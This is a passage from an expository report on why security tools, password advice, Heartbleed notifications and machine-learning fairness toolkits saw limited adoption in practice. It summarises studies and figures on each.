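The students rated each tool on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. A score over 68 is above average for software.

| Tool | What a clean result means | Score after short tasks | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| timecop | No leak in the code that ran during the test | 71 | 69 | 71 |
| haybale-pitchfork | No leak, within limits on how far it follows loops | 64 | 53 | 51 |
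| dudect | No statistical sign of a leak; no guarantee | 53 | 65 | 59 |
| MemSan | No leak in the code that ran during the test | 50 | 41 | 49 |
| BINSEC/REL | No leak, within limits on how far it follows loops | 34 | 39 | 46 |
| ctverif | No leak, by formal proof within its model | 31 | 34 | 32 |

Only timecop, a maintained equivalent of ctgrind, scored above average. ctverif, which offers the strongest guarantee, came last. Students did not trust its results noticeably more than the other tools' results, so its main scientific advantage was of little value to them.

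Documentation made a large difference. None of the students assigned to ctverif solved the second task, but three out of four solved the third after seeing a tutorial and worked solutions. One student asked why dudect's own documentation did not include the tutorial that the research team had written for the study.

The audits went much worse than the short tasks. Thirteen students had trouble installing the library they were auditing, and 16 had trouble compiling it in the form their tool required. Ten never got the tool to run on it. Twelve reported that they could not detect any leaks, although the leaks were there. The students reported 17 successful finds but often doubted their own work, and one wrote of "results that must be false due to my usage of the tool".

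Professional developers would know their own library and might have done better at compiling it. But the students had an easier start than any real user, because the research team had installed every tool for them, and installation can be the worst part. A user installing ctverif needs particular versions of other programs, which its documentation does not list, and has to patch some of those programs by hand. Only four or five students used each tool in the first half, so small differences in score mean little, but the gap between timecop and ctverif is wide.

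Academic incentives explain part of this, as they do for other cryptographic research. According to Fourné and colleagues, most of the tools were built in research projects to demonstrate a technique, with no plan to maintain them. In a count they cite of research software in general, users had to compile 70% of the items from source code, and only 3% came in a ready-made container.

Fourné and colleagues sent the makers of the six tools their results on why people do not use such research, and received four replies. All four expressed interest, and one said the project planned to link to the new tutorials and scripts.

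Some of the tools have found users since then, or already had them. Timecop is part of SUPERCOP, a collection of programs for measuring the speed of cryptographic code, so people who already use that collection have access to it. BINSEC/REL, one of the two lowest scorers, became part of the main Binsec program while the study was running. In May 2024 Ledger, a company that makes hardware wallets for cryptocurrency, described its own tool, which runs on top of Binsec (Ledger, 2024). Its engineers praised the academic program but noted that developers still had no simple way to check their code after every change, a gap that Ledger's tool addresses. One of the main difficulties was that someone had to write a special test program for each library. As with canaries, a company's engineers did the work of making a research result practical for regular use.

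Researchers keep developing new tools. *DALC-CT* (April 2026), for example, proposes another checker for constant-time behaviour. A fiftieth tool may well be technically better than the first 49, but technical quality does not seem to be what limited adoption of the earlier ones.

### The same warnings at a different moment

Facebook's experience with a tool called Infer suggests that much can depend on how a tool fits into people's work. Infer checks a program's code for errors without running it. It came out of academic research on separation logic, a mathematical method for reasoning about how programs use memory. That research led to a start-up, Monoidics, which Facebook bought in 2013.

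At first, Facebook ran Infer once a night on all of its Android app's code. The Infer team reviewed the results and assigned 20 to 30 problems to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. Developers acted on almost none of the warnings, even though the team believed that fewer than 20% were false alarms.

The team then ran Infer on each proposed code change and posted its findings as comments in the program where colleagues review changes. Developers resolved more than 70% of the reported problems, even though the analysis and its rate of false alarms were the same as before.

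Both percentages come from Facebook. The first is approximate, since the company has reported it as both "near zero" and 0%, and it is based on only those 20 to 30 problems. Even if developers had fixed two out of 20, the rate would have been 10%, so the small sample can't explain such a large increase. The cause is less certain, because the two arrangements differed in more than timing. The nightly list covered errors anywhere in the app, including old ones, while the comments covered only errors that the change under review had introduced. Developers are more likely to care about a faulty line they have just written than one they inherited.

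Facebook's developers gave two explanations that fit this. A warning from the nightly list interrupted their work and made them recall a different part of the program. It also often reached the wrong person, since the author of the faulty code might have changed teams or left the company. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) describes a similar problem with warnings that arrive after a change is in the main code. They go into a task list, where one engineer can easily have hundreds of tasks waiting, and important warnings get lost among trivial ones.

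Infer had to be fast to comment in time. It analysed only what a change affected, so it took about 15 minutes on an average change, compared with more than an hour for a whole app. By 2019, Facebook's developers had resolved more than 100,000 problems that Infer had flagged.

Infer's success is little evidence that companies will adopt outside tools. By the time of the nightly runs, Facebook owned the technology and employed people to improve it. Those employees could see the first attempt fail, ask colleagues why, and change the review system. A university group that sent Facebook the same list of 30 problems would probably also have heard nothing back, and would have had no way to learn that the timing was the reason.

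### Password advice on leading websites

Advice asks less of a company than a tool does. A website can follow most of the research on passwords by changing a few rules on its sign-up page. In *Most top websites are not following best practices in their password policies*, the computer scientists Kevin Lee, Sten Sjöberg and Arvind Narayanan list three recommendations from this research:

- Block passwords that have appeared in data breaches or are easy to guess.
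- Show a strength meter that gives people useful feedback as they type.
- Do not force people to include particular kinds of character, such as capitals, digits or symbols.

The third recommendation surprises many people. Requiring a capital letter, a digit and a symbol makes passwords harder to remember but does little to make them harder to guess. For example, "P@$$w0rd" meets the requirement and is one of the most common passwords in use.

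Lee, Sjöberg and Narayanan (2022), in *Password policies of most top websites fail to follow best practices*, examined 120 of the most popular websites. They worked out each site's policy from the outside, partly by trying to register with 40 very common passwords, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Study Reveals Top Websites Fail to Follow Password Best Practices*. They found that 75% of the sites let people choose the most common passwords, 45% required particular kinds of characters, and only 13% followed all the relevant advice.

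This is a strong test because outsiders could check the policies themselves instead of relying on what companies said. It is also strict, since a site that follows only two of the three recommendations counts as a failure. The results look better when each recommendation is counted separately. A quarter of the sites blocked the most common passwords, and 55% did not require particular kinds of character. But a site can follow the recommendation against character requirements by doing nothing, so the 55% may include many sites that never considered the question.

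Some of the sites that ignored current research were following older advice. Help Net Security's *Many popular websites still cling to password creation policies from 1985* traces the habit back four decades. Such advice can persist long after researchers have changed their minds, because nobody at the company has a reason to revisit it. A study that counted every website following security advice as an adopter of current research would wrongly include these sites.

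A larger study found similar results for less famous sites. *Measuring Website Password Creation Policies At Scale* (2023) noted that earlier audits were small because they relied on manual work. For this study, researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology automatically created accounts on more than 20,000 sites. Help Net Security reports that 88% of the sites allowed passwords known from data breaches, 39% accepted "123456", and 12% accepted single-character passwords. The two studies tested somewhat different things, but leading websites don't appear to have been unusually careless.

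A more recent audit by NordPass, which sells a password manager, found that only 1% of websites met what it considered best practice, according to TechRadar. However, NordPass required a mixture of character types, which researchers advise against. A website that followed the research exactly could fail NordPass's test, so the fall from 13% to 1% is not evidence that uptake has declined.

### Security practices over twelve years

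The password audits cover one narrow subject at single points in time. The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), a programme that has assessed companies' software security since 2008, provides a broader record. In each assessment, consultants interview about 20 people at a company and record which activities on a standard list the company carries out. By 2020 the list contained 121 activities, from basic network security to specialised forms of testing.

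*Infiltrating Security into Development* (Weir, Migues and colleagues, 2021) analysed 322 of these assessments at 211 companies, which together employed about 675,000 software developers. It focused on the 43 activities that developers and testers carry out themselves, rather than those run by a central security group. Since 2015, 12 of the 43 had each been in use in more than half of the assessments. The other 31 were less common, and many were rare. For instance, companies hired outside experts to try to break into their software in 86% of assessments, but used customised fuzz testing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it fails, in only 8%.

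Many companies adopted automatic tools for reviewing code, but few did the extra work of tailoring them to their own software. Automatic tools used alongside human reviewers appeared in 72% of assessments, while tools with rules tailored to the company's own code appeared in 15%.

Weir and colleagues sorted the activities by purpose, and the results differ a good deal between the groups.

| Purpose | Activities on the list | Found in more than half of assessments |
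|---|---|---|
| Responding to flaws found after release | 7 | 4 (57%) |
| Detecting flaws already in the code | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| Preventing flaws in the first place | 16 | 2 (13%) |

Weir and colleagues suggest that companies find it easier to justify spending on a response to a known flaw than on prevention, whose benefit is hard to measure in advance. Companies also tended to adopt preventive activities slightly later than detection, even though some research that Weir and colleagues cite finds prevention more cost-effective.

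The preference has weakened over time. None of these activities grew consistently until 2015. Over the next five years, the average number of preventive activities per assessment roughly doubled, and the number of detection activities rose by about 30%. Weir and colleagues mention regulation and growing threats as possible causes. Part of the change could be because different companies took part each year, though the mix appears to have been fairly stable after 2015.

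Seventy of the companies were assessed more than once, with a median of about two and a half years between assessments, and the record shows that they sometimes dropped security activities. Mandatory code review for all projects was among the five activities companies most often took up between assessments (20%) and also among the five they most often dropped (13%). Some of these losses may be reasonable. Weir and colleagues think companies gave up certain central controls because developers were taking over responsibility for security.

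These figures probably overstate adoption across the industry. Every company chose to take part, paid for the assessment and already had a software security group. In a sample of the named participants, more than half were among the world's 2,000 largest public companies. The list also records what companies do regardless of where the idea came from, so it shows how quickly security practices spread but not how many started with outside researchers.

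### Warnings about Heartbleed

To measure what difference a recommendation made, researchers need a similar group that did not receive it. They rarely have one, but they did when studying the response to Heartbleed, a flaw that became public on 7 April 2014.

The flaw was in OpenSSL, a library that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. One feature let a computer check that a connection was still open by sending a short message for the server to send back. The message included its own stated length, which OpenSSL did not check. An attacker could send one letter and claim that it was 60,000 characters long. The server would return the letter, followed by nearly 60,000 characters of whatever was next to it in memory, possibly including passwords or the server's private key.

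*The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) estimates that between 24% and 55% of encrypted websites among the million most popular were initially vulnerable to the Heartbleed bug. All but five of the top 100 sites were patched within 24 hours. Among encrypted sites in the top million, 11% were still vulnerable after two days and 3% after almost two months.

Three weeks after the announcement, the team scanned the internet and found nearly 590,000 servers and devices still vulnerable. They set aside devices such as printers and routers, whose owners often had no way to install a fix, and looked up the official contact address for the network behind each remaining server. After a few more exclusions, about 150,000 servers remained. The team divided the contacts at random into two groups. Group A received an email on 28 April with a list of its vulnerable servers and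 a link to instructions. Group B received the same email on 7 May and served as an unwarned comparison group until then.

| Time since Group A's email | Group A (notified) | Group B (not yet notified) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 20.6% | 10.8% | 9.8 points |
| 8 days | 39.5% | 26.8% | 12.7 points |

The percentages are the shares of contacts that had corrected at least one server on their list. After eight days, notified contacts were 47% more likely to have done so. Group A had 2,308 contacts and Group B had about as many, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 10 to 15 percentage points for the difference, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

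Of every 100 contacts emailed, roughly 40 had begun to act after eight days. About 27 of them would have done so without the email, and 13 acted because of it. The team therefore had to email about eight contacts to gain one additional response. Looking only at Group A would have made the email's effect seem three times as large as it was.

The experiment is limited as evidence of lasting benefit. A contact with 100 vulnerable servers counted as having reacted if it corrected just one of them. Once Group B received its own email, it caught up, and both groups levelled off at around 57%. The experiment does not show how many of Group B would eventually have acted without an email, so the emails may partly have brought forward corrections that would have happened anyway.

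Replies to the emails were a poor guide to whether the recipients acted. More than 77% of the contacts in Group A never answered, but three weeks later 59% of those had begun to correct their servers. Only 59 replies clearly came from a person. A researcher who sends a company a finding and hears nothing back may be too quick to conclude that nobody used it.

All 17 contacts who answered a short questionnaire already knew about Heartbleed and had taken some action before the email came. Most said that they did not control the servers it listed or that their own scans had missed them. The group is small and probably conscientious, but the answers suggest that lack of information was not the main obstacle and that the useful part of the email was the list of specific servers.

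Operators were also much better at the simplest step, installing the corrected software, than at the others. This closed the hole, but an attacker might already have copied a server's private key, so operators also needed to replace the key and the certificate issued for it. Of the sites still vulnerable after two days, only 10% replaced their certificates within the next month, and 14% of those kept the old key, which made the replacement useless. Only about 9% of the sites in this group therefore replaced both. The episode also did not lead more sites to adopt forward secrecy, a way of exchanging keys that keeps past traffic safe if somebody later steals the private key. Its use had been rising for months but stopped rising after April.

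Later campaigns produced smaller effects. When other researchers notified the owners of more than 44,000 vulnerable websites, those owners fixed only a slightly larger share than owners in a comparison group did. Heartbleed was exceptionally famous and easy to fix, so its 13-point effect may be close to the largest achievable by email.

### Comparing tools, advice and warnings

The percentages above measure different stages of adoption. Infer's 70% is the share of warnings that developers acted on after the company had adopted the tool. The 13% for passwords is the share of companies that followed the advice. A tool that only reports problems does not help unless a company installs it and the people who read its reports act on them.

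The table compares the records at two levels of use. Partial use means practitioners did some of what the research called for, and full use means they did all of it or made it routine.

| Research output | Possible users | Partial use | Full or routine use | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for detecting timing leaks | 44 developers of 27 libraries | Not counted here | Not routine | 12 years after ctgrind |
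| Password advice | 120 leading websites | 25% blocked the commonest passwords | 13% | Years; the research was well established |
| Heartbleed emails | 2,308 notified contacts | 39.5%, against 26.8% without an email | Not measured | 8 days |
| General advice to replace keys after Heartbleed | Sites still vulnerable after two days | 10% replaced certificates | About 9% also changed the key | One month |

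About one site in eight fully followed the advice on passwords, and about one in eleven fully followed the advice on keys. The sites advised on keys had already been slow to react, so their rate is probably lower than average. Partial adoption was more common, especially when the request was specific and required only one action. These records give no reason to expect most companies to fully adopt a sound recommendation on their own.

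The password figure is the most useful of these for an estimate, because it has a clear list of companies and a test that outsiders could apply to all of them. An interval for the rate at similar websites would run from about 8% to 20%. The password figure is close to the one in ten found earlier for memory defences, but that was a share of methods rather than companies. The password advice also had wide support among researchers, so a new and little-known recommendation would presumably be adopted less often.

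Each record is also incomplete. The survey of library developers covered open-source projects, and companies with private cryptographic code may use the tools without saying so. Outside audits can show what a website does but not whether its engineers read the research. Only the notification experiments had a comparison group, so the 13% may include websites that arrived at the same rules on their own.

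## What happened to fairness toolkits after their release

Library developers didn't use the tools for finding timing leaks, largely because the tools were hard to install and took a lot of time. The makers of fairness toolkits tried to avoid those problems. A fairness toolkit is a software library that measures differences in how a model treats groups of people and offers ways to reduce them. IBM released AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) in 2018, and Microsoft released Fairlearn soon afterwards. Both are free and come with tutorials, and each had a large company behind it. Their record therefore helps show how much good packaging can increase the use of research.

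In *AI Fairness 360*, Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018) say a main aim of their toolkit was to move fairness algorithms from research into industry. The first version offered 71 metrics, which measure unfairness in data or in a model's decisions, and nine mitigation algorithms, which try to reduce it. Based on the publication dates in the paper, the median algorithm was three years old when the toolkit came out, and the oldest were six. That is faster than the eight years stack canaries took to reach the main GCC compiler, but the compiler's users then got canaries with little effort, while someone still has to import a fairness toolkit and decide what to do with the results.

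### Measuring a gap in loan approvals

Suppose a lender has records of 100 past applications and wants to train a model on them. The figures are invented.

| Group | Approved | Refused | Total | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 40 | 20 | 60 | 66.7% |
| Women | 20 | 20 | 40 | 50.0% |
| Everyone | 60 | 40 | 100 | 60.0% |

The demographic parity difference is the gap between the highest and lowest approval rates among the groups. Here it is 66.7 − 50.0 = 16.7 percentage points, and zero would mean that men and women were approved at the same rate. Its name in AIF360 is the statistical parity difference. A practitioner can calculate it for past decisions or for a finished model's decisions, usually with one line of code, without changing the data or the model.

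The demographic parity difference does not account for whether applicants would repay. If 40 of the men and 20 of the women would have repaid, and the lender approved only those applicants, the gap would still be 16.7 points. The equal opportunity difference compares approval rates only among applicants who would repay, so it would be zero. The lender could also bring the demographic parity difference to zero by refusing ten more men, but that would help no one. Bellamy and colleagues note that no model can satisfy every definition of fairness at once. They therefore included many metrics, and the user has to choose one that suits the case.

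### Reweighing the same applications

Reweighing, which Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders published in 2012, changes how much each past application counts when the lender trains its model. If approval had nothing to do with sex, the overall approval rate of 60% would lead one to expect 36 approvals among the 60 men and 24 among the 40 women. Each application's weight is the expected number in its category, such as approved women, divided by the actual number.

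| Category | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men approved | 40 | 36 | 0.9 |
| Men refused | 20 | 24 | 1.2 |
| Women approved | 20 | 24 | 1.2 |
| Women refused | 20 | 16 | 0.8 |

In general, for a group g and an outcome y, the weight is

w(g, y) = (number in g × number with outcome y) ÷ (total number × number in g with outcome y)

For approved women, this gives (40 × 60) ÷ (100 × 20) = 1.2. The 20 approved women now count as 24 out of 40, and the 40 approved men count as 36 out of 60. Both groups have a weighted approval rate of 60%, so the gap in the training data is zero.

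The model's decisions may still differ between men and women because it uses information such as income and occupation, which can be related to sex, so the lender has to measure the gap again after training. Reweighing also requires the lender to have access to the training data and be willing to retrain the model. Other mitigation methods alter the training procedure or adjust the decisions of a finished model. All of these methods change which applicants get loans, and someone at the lender has to take responsibility for that change.

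The makers of the toolkits found that mitigation could work. When Bellamy and colleagues tested AIF360 on census data about income, reweighing improved fairness with little loss of accuracy. Another method improved fairness considerably but made the model much less accurate, and two others had little effect. For Microsoft, Dudík, Chen and colleagues tested Fairlearn on a set of loan applications in *Assessing and mitigating unfairness in credit models with the Fairlearn toolkit* (2020). Its algorithms cut a disparity between men and women from 8 percentage points to 1, with no statistically significant impact on the lender. The same team warned that no toolkit would "solve" fairness. The people who ran these tests had built or promoted the software, but the results make it unlikely that practitioners avoided the toolkits simply because mitigation never works.

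### Who imports the toolkits

For *Fairness Set and Forgotten* (October 2025), Cannavale, Voria and colleagues searched GitHub, a site where people share code, for public Python programs that import any of seven fairness toolkits, including AIF360 and Fairlearn. They ran the search in March 2025 and found 1,096 repositories, or project folders. Two of the researchers independently sorted every repository by purpose, then settled their disagreements.

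| Type of repository | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code for repeating a published study | 275 | 25.1% |
| Course material and other academic code | 258 | 23.6% |
| Purpose unclear | 197 | 18.0% |
| Fairness tools, including copies of the toolkits | 130 | 11.9% |
| General machine-learning tools | 84 | 7.7% |
| Applied projects | 31 | 2.8% |
| Toy projects | 25 | 2.3% |
| Other | 95 | 8.7% |

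The published counts add up to 1,095. Nearly half of the repositories belonged to the first two categories, so the toolkits' public users were mainly researchers and students. Only 31 were applied projects, in which someone was developing or using a particular model for a practical purpose. Cannavale and colleagues then removed copies, duplicates and projects that mentioned a toolkit only in documentation or sample code, which left 20. Their list accounts for ten of the 11 removed projects, six of which were copies of KServe, a platform for running models.

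The 2.8% is a share of only the repositories that import a toolkit. As a share of all machine-learning projects, the figure must be far lower. Cannavale and colleagues cite GitHub's count of nearly 150,000 public AI projects in 2024, and all 1,096 repositories that import a toolkit would make up less than 1% of that number. The comparison is rough, because many AI projects make no decisions about people and have little use for a fairness toolkit.

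Some of the 197 repositories whose purpose was unclear may be applied projects. If applied projects were as common in that group as among the other repositories, the total would rise from 31 to about 38. Some of the general machine-learning tools may also provide fairness metrics to users who never import a toolkit themselves.

Several of the final 20 projects, however, look like coursework. Two have the course code IE7374 in their names, and one of these also has "Fall2024" and what appears to be a group number. Ten of the 20, including those two, have histories that begin and end between 19 September and 17 December 2024, roughly the length of a university term. KServe had 4,099 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to follow, while none of the other 19 had more than two. Small or student projects may still be serious and have practical uses, but these 20 are not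 evidence of 20 companies running the models on customers. The search also couldn't cover code that companies keep private.

### Many measurements and few mitigations

Cannavale and colleagues classified each toolkit function as measurement or mitigation and counted how often the latest version of each project called it. Of 106 calls across the 20 projects, 99 (93%) were to measurement functions and 7 (7%) were to mitigation functions. Fairlearn's metrics accounted for 50 calls, and one set of AIF360's metrics accounted for another 27.

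Of the seven mitigation calls, three changed how a model was trained and four adjusted the decisions of a finished model. None used reweighing or any other method that changes the data before training, although Bellamy and colleagues had recommended reweighing when the user can modify the data. Some practitioners may have reweighed their data without the toolkit, since the weights in the loan example took only four divisions to calculate. The search would also have missed any function that programmers renamed when importing it, so the count of 106 is a minimum.

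The ratio of 99 measurement calls to 7 mitigation calls exaggerates the difference in one respect, because correct use can involve several measurements for each mitigation. A practitioner who reweighs the loan data once might measure the gap before and after, then repeat both measurements for age and ethnicity, which makes six measurement calls and one mitigation call. Counting projects instead of calls avoids this problem. Mitigation appeared in four of the 20 projects (20%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 42%).

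Some of the other 16 projects may have had good reason not to call a mitigation function. Five of the 20 forecast share prices, air quality or energy use, where it is hard to say whom a mitigation algorithm would protect. In other projects, the measured gap may have been small, or the developers may have responded by collecting more data.

Programmers said little about their reasons in the notes they attached to their changes. Cannavale and colleagues examined the notes for 128 changes that added, removed or altered calls to a toolkit. A computer analysis grouped 35 of the notes under general updates to a model or its inputs, and another 32 under adding or uploading files. Words such as "debias" and "reweight" appeared in fewer than 5% of the notes.

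The team also estimated how long toolkit code stayed in the projects. The median was about 620 days for measurement code and 140 days for mitigation code. These figures need caution. Nineteen of the 20 projects had less than 620 days of recorded history, so the measurement median cannot describe a typical project. KServe, which has six years of history, may strongly influence it.

Most of these lifetimes also ended when the record did, with the code still in place. Developers removed only two measurement functions and two mitigation functions, though there were far fewer mitigation functions to remove, and both were removed within a month. Cannavale and colleagues add that mitigation generally arrived one to two years after measurement, which would leave it less time in the record. However, only three of the 20 projects had histories longer than a year, so this delay can't be typical of individual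 projects. The low number of mitigation calls is better evidence than the difference in lifetimes.

Code can also stay in a file for years without anyone running it. Cannavale and colleagues report that developers tended to add metrics early and then leave them alone, a pattern they call "set-and-forget". The lender in the example might have measured its gap in 2022, when the gap was small, and never noticed that it had grown as different people began to apply.

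Cannavale and colleagues suggest that mitigation is rare because it interferes with the rest of the system, can reduce accuracy and may not fit the software a team already uses. In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) point out that some methods also discriminate directly, because they set different approval thresholds for different groups. A lender might reasonably hesitate to approve women at a lower score than men, even to close a gap it considers unfair. Companies in the software security assessments similarly adopted a larger share of the practices for detecting flaws than of those for preventing them.

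### How practitioners worked with the toolkits

Public code shows what people kept but not what confused them or made them give up. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) asked 11 practitioners who were new to the toolkits to think aloud while using them. The researchers then ran an anonymous online survey, with 21 to 56 responses per question, to find out how widely their findings applied.

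Some practitioners with a regression problem, in which a model predicts a quantity, recast it to fit the toolkit's functions. Fairness research has concentrated on decisions with two outcomes, such as approving or refusing a loan, and much of AIF360 assumes decisions of this kind.

For example, a lender's model might offer men an average of $9,000 and women an average of $6,000. To use a metric designed for yes-or-no decisions, a practitioner might count every offer above $5,000 as favourable. If all the offers are above $5,000, the toolkit will correctly calculate a demographic parity difference of zero, but the report won't show the $3,000 gap that was the lender's actual problem.

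Other practitioners thought removing sex from the data would fix unfairness. This seldom works, because a model can get much of the same information from occupation, working hours or other details. The lending model that Dudík and colleagues tested did not use sex as an input but still had the disparity of 8 percentage points. If the lender deletes the column altogether, it also can't measure the gap.

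Ten of the 11 practitioners required a toolkit to fit their existing pipelines, the programs that prepare data, train a model and put it into use. Similarly, Facebook's developers had responded to Infer's warnings only once the warnings appeared in a program they already worked in. A Python library is easy to try on a laptop, but a team whose models run in another system may have to rebuild part of that system to use the library regularly.

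The survey also suggests that many practitioners had no routine that a toolkit could fit into. Only 5 of 31 respondents (16%, with an interval from about 7% to 33%) had a defined process for fairness. Of the 24 who answered a question about demand from stakeholders, 22 called it important, so the person who would install the toolkit may not be the one who decides whether fairness work happens. These answers can't be combined into a single rate of use because different people answered different questions.

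IBM's team had seen a similar problem with beginners before releasing AIF360. Early designs for an online demonstration required visitors to choose a dataset, one or two characteristics to check, and one of up to five metrics. Bellamy and colleagues found that this overwhelmed even people familiar with AI, who were not yet equipped to make these choices. They simplified the demonstration so that visitors chose only a dataset at first, then saw results for all five metrics. This helped people get started, but a practitioner with a real model still has to decide which metric matters.

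Balayn and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners as they worked on a model to predict which patients would return to hospital. Twenty already knew Fairlearn or AIF360. The other ten received a tutorial on one of the toolkits and then attempted a second, similar task. Before the tutorial, these ten did not naturally consider fairness. Afterwards they discussed unfair predictions, compared metrics and began to think about mitigation.

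But 12 of the 30 participants used the toolkits uncritically, either running every available metric without considering what each one meant or accepting a model once some arbitrarily chosen figure looked good enough. Six of the ten beginners did this, compared with two of the 11 most experienced participants. One participant said that "fairness for many companies is just a small checkbox". The tutorial and the interviewers' questions may have raised awareness as much as the software did, and one participant said the discussion had mattered more. The participants were unpaid volunteers, some of them from the toolkits' own online communities, so an ordinary team might show less interest.

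### Why people who know the toolkits use them

*From Expectation to Habit* (Voria, Lambiase and colleagues, 2024) gives some reason to doubt that easier software would attract more users, despite the practical obstacles. Its main survey received 181 responses from software practitioners recruited through Prolific, a service that finds participants for research. Respondents rated statements about what they expected from fairness toolkits, how easy they found them, and whether colleagues and employers supported their use. They also reported how often they used the toolkits.

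Voria and colleagues then estimated how strongly each factor was linked to the intention to use a toolkit, holding the others constant. A respondent whose expectation of the toolkits' performance was one standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary) higher had an intention to use them about 0.47 standard deviations higher. The figure for habit was 0.32. Habit had the strongest link to reported use, at 0.54, compared with 0.16 for intention. Ease of use, pressure from colleagues, organisational support and enjoyment had no statistically significant effect.

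Practitioners who expect a toolkit to help them do their job are more inclined to use it, and Voria and colleagues advise vendors to offer real cases instead of theoretical proofs. The result for habit is less useful, because people who use a toolkit regularly use it often almost by definition, but it does fit the finding that a toolkit needs a place in existing routines.

The results for ease and organisational support seem to contradict Deng and colleagues' study, in which practitioners cared a great deal about compatibility and demand. This may be because Voria and colleagues favoured respondents who were already highly familiar with fairness and its toolkits at work. Anyone who gave up during installation, or whose manager had no interest, was less likely to be in the sample. The effort of adopting a toolkit may therefore deter many people, even if it matters little to those who have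 already adopted one.

This selection also means that the survey cannot provide an adoption rate. Even if all 181 respondents used a toolkit daily, we would learn only that some people do. The survey compared levels of use among people who already knew about the toolkits, so its findings apply to persuading teams that already know about them.

### Rates of public use

The GitHub study provides the only counts of actual use here. Those counts can be expressed as a share of either all projects that import a toolkit or only the applied projects among them.

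| What is counted | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Applied projects, before removing copies and duplicates | 31 of 1,096 importers | 2.8% |
| Applied projects, after removing them | 20 of 1,096 importers | 1.8% |
| The same, without the ten from the autumn 2024 term | 10 of 1,096 importers | 0.9% |
| Applied projects with mitigation | 4 of 20 applied projects | 20% |
| Applied projects with mitigation | 4 of 1,096 importers | 0.4% |

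The search took place about six and a half years after AIF360 came out, so looking too soon doesn't fully explain the low counts. The counts cover only public code and cannot show whether any of the 20 models made decisions about real people. None of these studies took a list of companies that could use a fairness toolkit and counted how many did.

The 1.8% is therefore a poor starting estimate of the chance that a company will use a given piece of research. It depends on who publishes code that includes a toolkit, so a popular university course could raise or lower it without any company changing what it does. The 20% is easier to apply elsewhere. About one in five applied projects that had imported a toolkit went on to use a function that changes the model or its decisions. Someone estimating the adoption of a method that alters a system could reasonably start with about a fifth of the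 estimate for a comparable measuring tool, while allowing for anything from a twelfth to two-fifths.

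## Why fairness research stalled inside companies

Few of the practitioners Deng and colleagues surveyed had a defined process for fairness work, so in most teams someone would have had to bring in a toolkit on their own initiative and find time to use it. Several research groups interviewed employees between about 2018 and 2022 about how companies organise this work. They spoke mostly to people who already cared about fairness, so the interviews are most useful for showing what stops willing people from doing the work.

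### What product teams needed

In *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners on 25 product teams at ten large companies. They then ran an anonymous survey, and 267 people completed at least part of it. They found some interviewees by contacting teams whose products had received bad press for unfairness, and they distributed the survey through personal contacts and online forums, so both groups were probably more interested in fairness than average.

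Academic researchers had focused on algorithms that reduce a model's bias without changing its training data, but most of the teams interviewed looked to the data first. Among survey respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, 73% said the team had collected more training data, the most common response.

One engineer worked on software that scores school essays. To score African American students fairly, the model needed high-scoring essays by these students, which were rare in the data the company collected. The engineer wanted to know which schools to collect essays from without paying people to score every essay. A method such as reweighing can give more weight to the few existing examples, but it can't supply new ones.

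Teams also had trouble judging how much data they needed. A developer of image-captioning software said the team's first estimates were often wrong, and it could take two weeks to find out. Two-thirds of survey respondents said help with such estimates would be very or extremely useful.

Some fairness problems were easier to solve outside the model. The same team's captioning system kept labelling female doctors as nurses, so the team replaced both labels with "healthcare professional". The fix required no fairness algorithm, and a search of the team's code for toolkit functions would have missed it.

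The other main need was help finding problems. Teams often learned of serious ones from customers or the press, and about half of the survey respondents said it was very or extremely accurate that serious problems emerged only after release. Of the respondents whose teams had found no fairness problems, 80% suspected there might be some.

Most published fairness tests require knowing the sex or ethnicity of each person in the data, and many companies don't have this information. In the United States, for example, privacy law and school policies typically prevent makers of educational software from collecting it about individual pupils. One team working on automated hiring built a tool that guessed people's sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, but decided the guesses were too unreliable to use. Of the survey respondents asked about testing without such data, 70% said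 tools for it would be very or extremely useful.

About 31% of all survey respondents said that their team had found a possible fairness problem, and 21% said that it had tried to fix one. If the same teams are behind both answers, about two-thirds of those that found a problem tried to fix it. That is much higher than the share of applied projects on GitHub that used a toolkit's mitigation functions, which was one in five, partly because the survey figure includes fixes of any kind. The survey answers are also self-reported, and they don't show whether the fixes worked.

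### Who owned the work

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. "Responsible AI" is a broad term for work on fairness, transparency, accountability and related concerns. The researchers recruited through referrals and left out people who only did research, because they wanted to speak to those whose work affected products.

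Of the 26 interviewees, 14 worked alone on responsible AI, and 11 did it as volunteers outside their official jobs. Because everyone in the sample was already doing the work, these figures cannot show how many companies rely on volunteers. One interviewee described raising fairness problems and facing the question "Whose job is this?" Some volunteers did not know how to present the work in their performance reviews. Companies mostly measured employees by revenue, clicks or new users, and it was hard to show that preventing a harm had improved any of these.

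Interviewees most often said their organisations acted when the press or a regulator put pressure on them. In several cases, managers set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were close to release. Before then, an outside researcher who approached one of these companies would have found people interested in a new method but with no official time to try it.

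*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) reports similar accounts from 48 practitioners at 12 technology companies, gathered through 14 exploratory interviews and then workshops where practitioners helped design a fairness checklist. Participants said fairness work depended largely on a few committed individuals. One data scientist said engineers would occasionally notice something that looked unfair, discuss it among themselves and find a fix for that case.

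People who raised concerns worried about being seen as obstacles. One participant called themselves "the annoying squeaky wheel". Another had heard senior employees tell junior designers to do the ethical thing and not worry about their careers, and pointed out that this is easier to say from a senior position.

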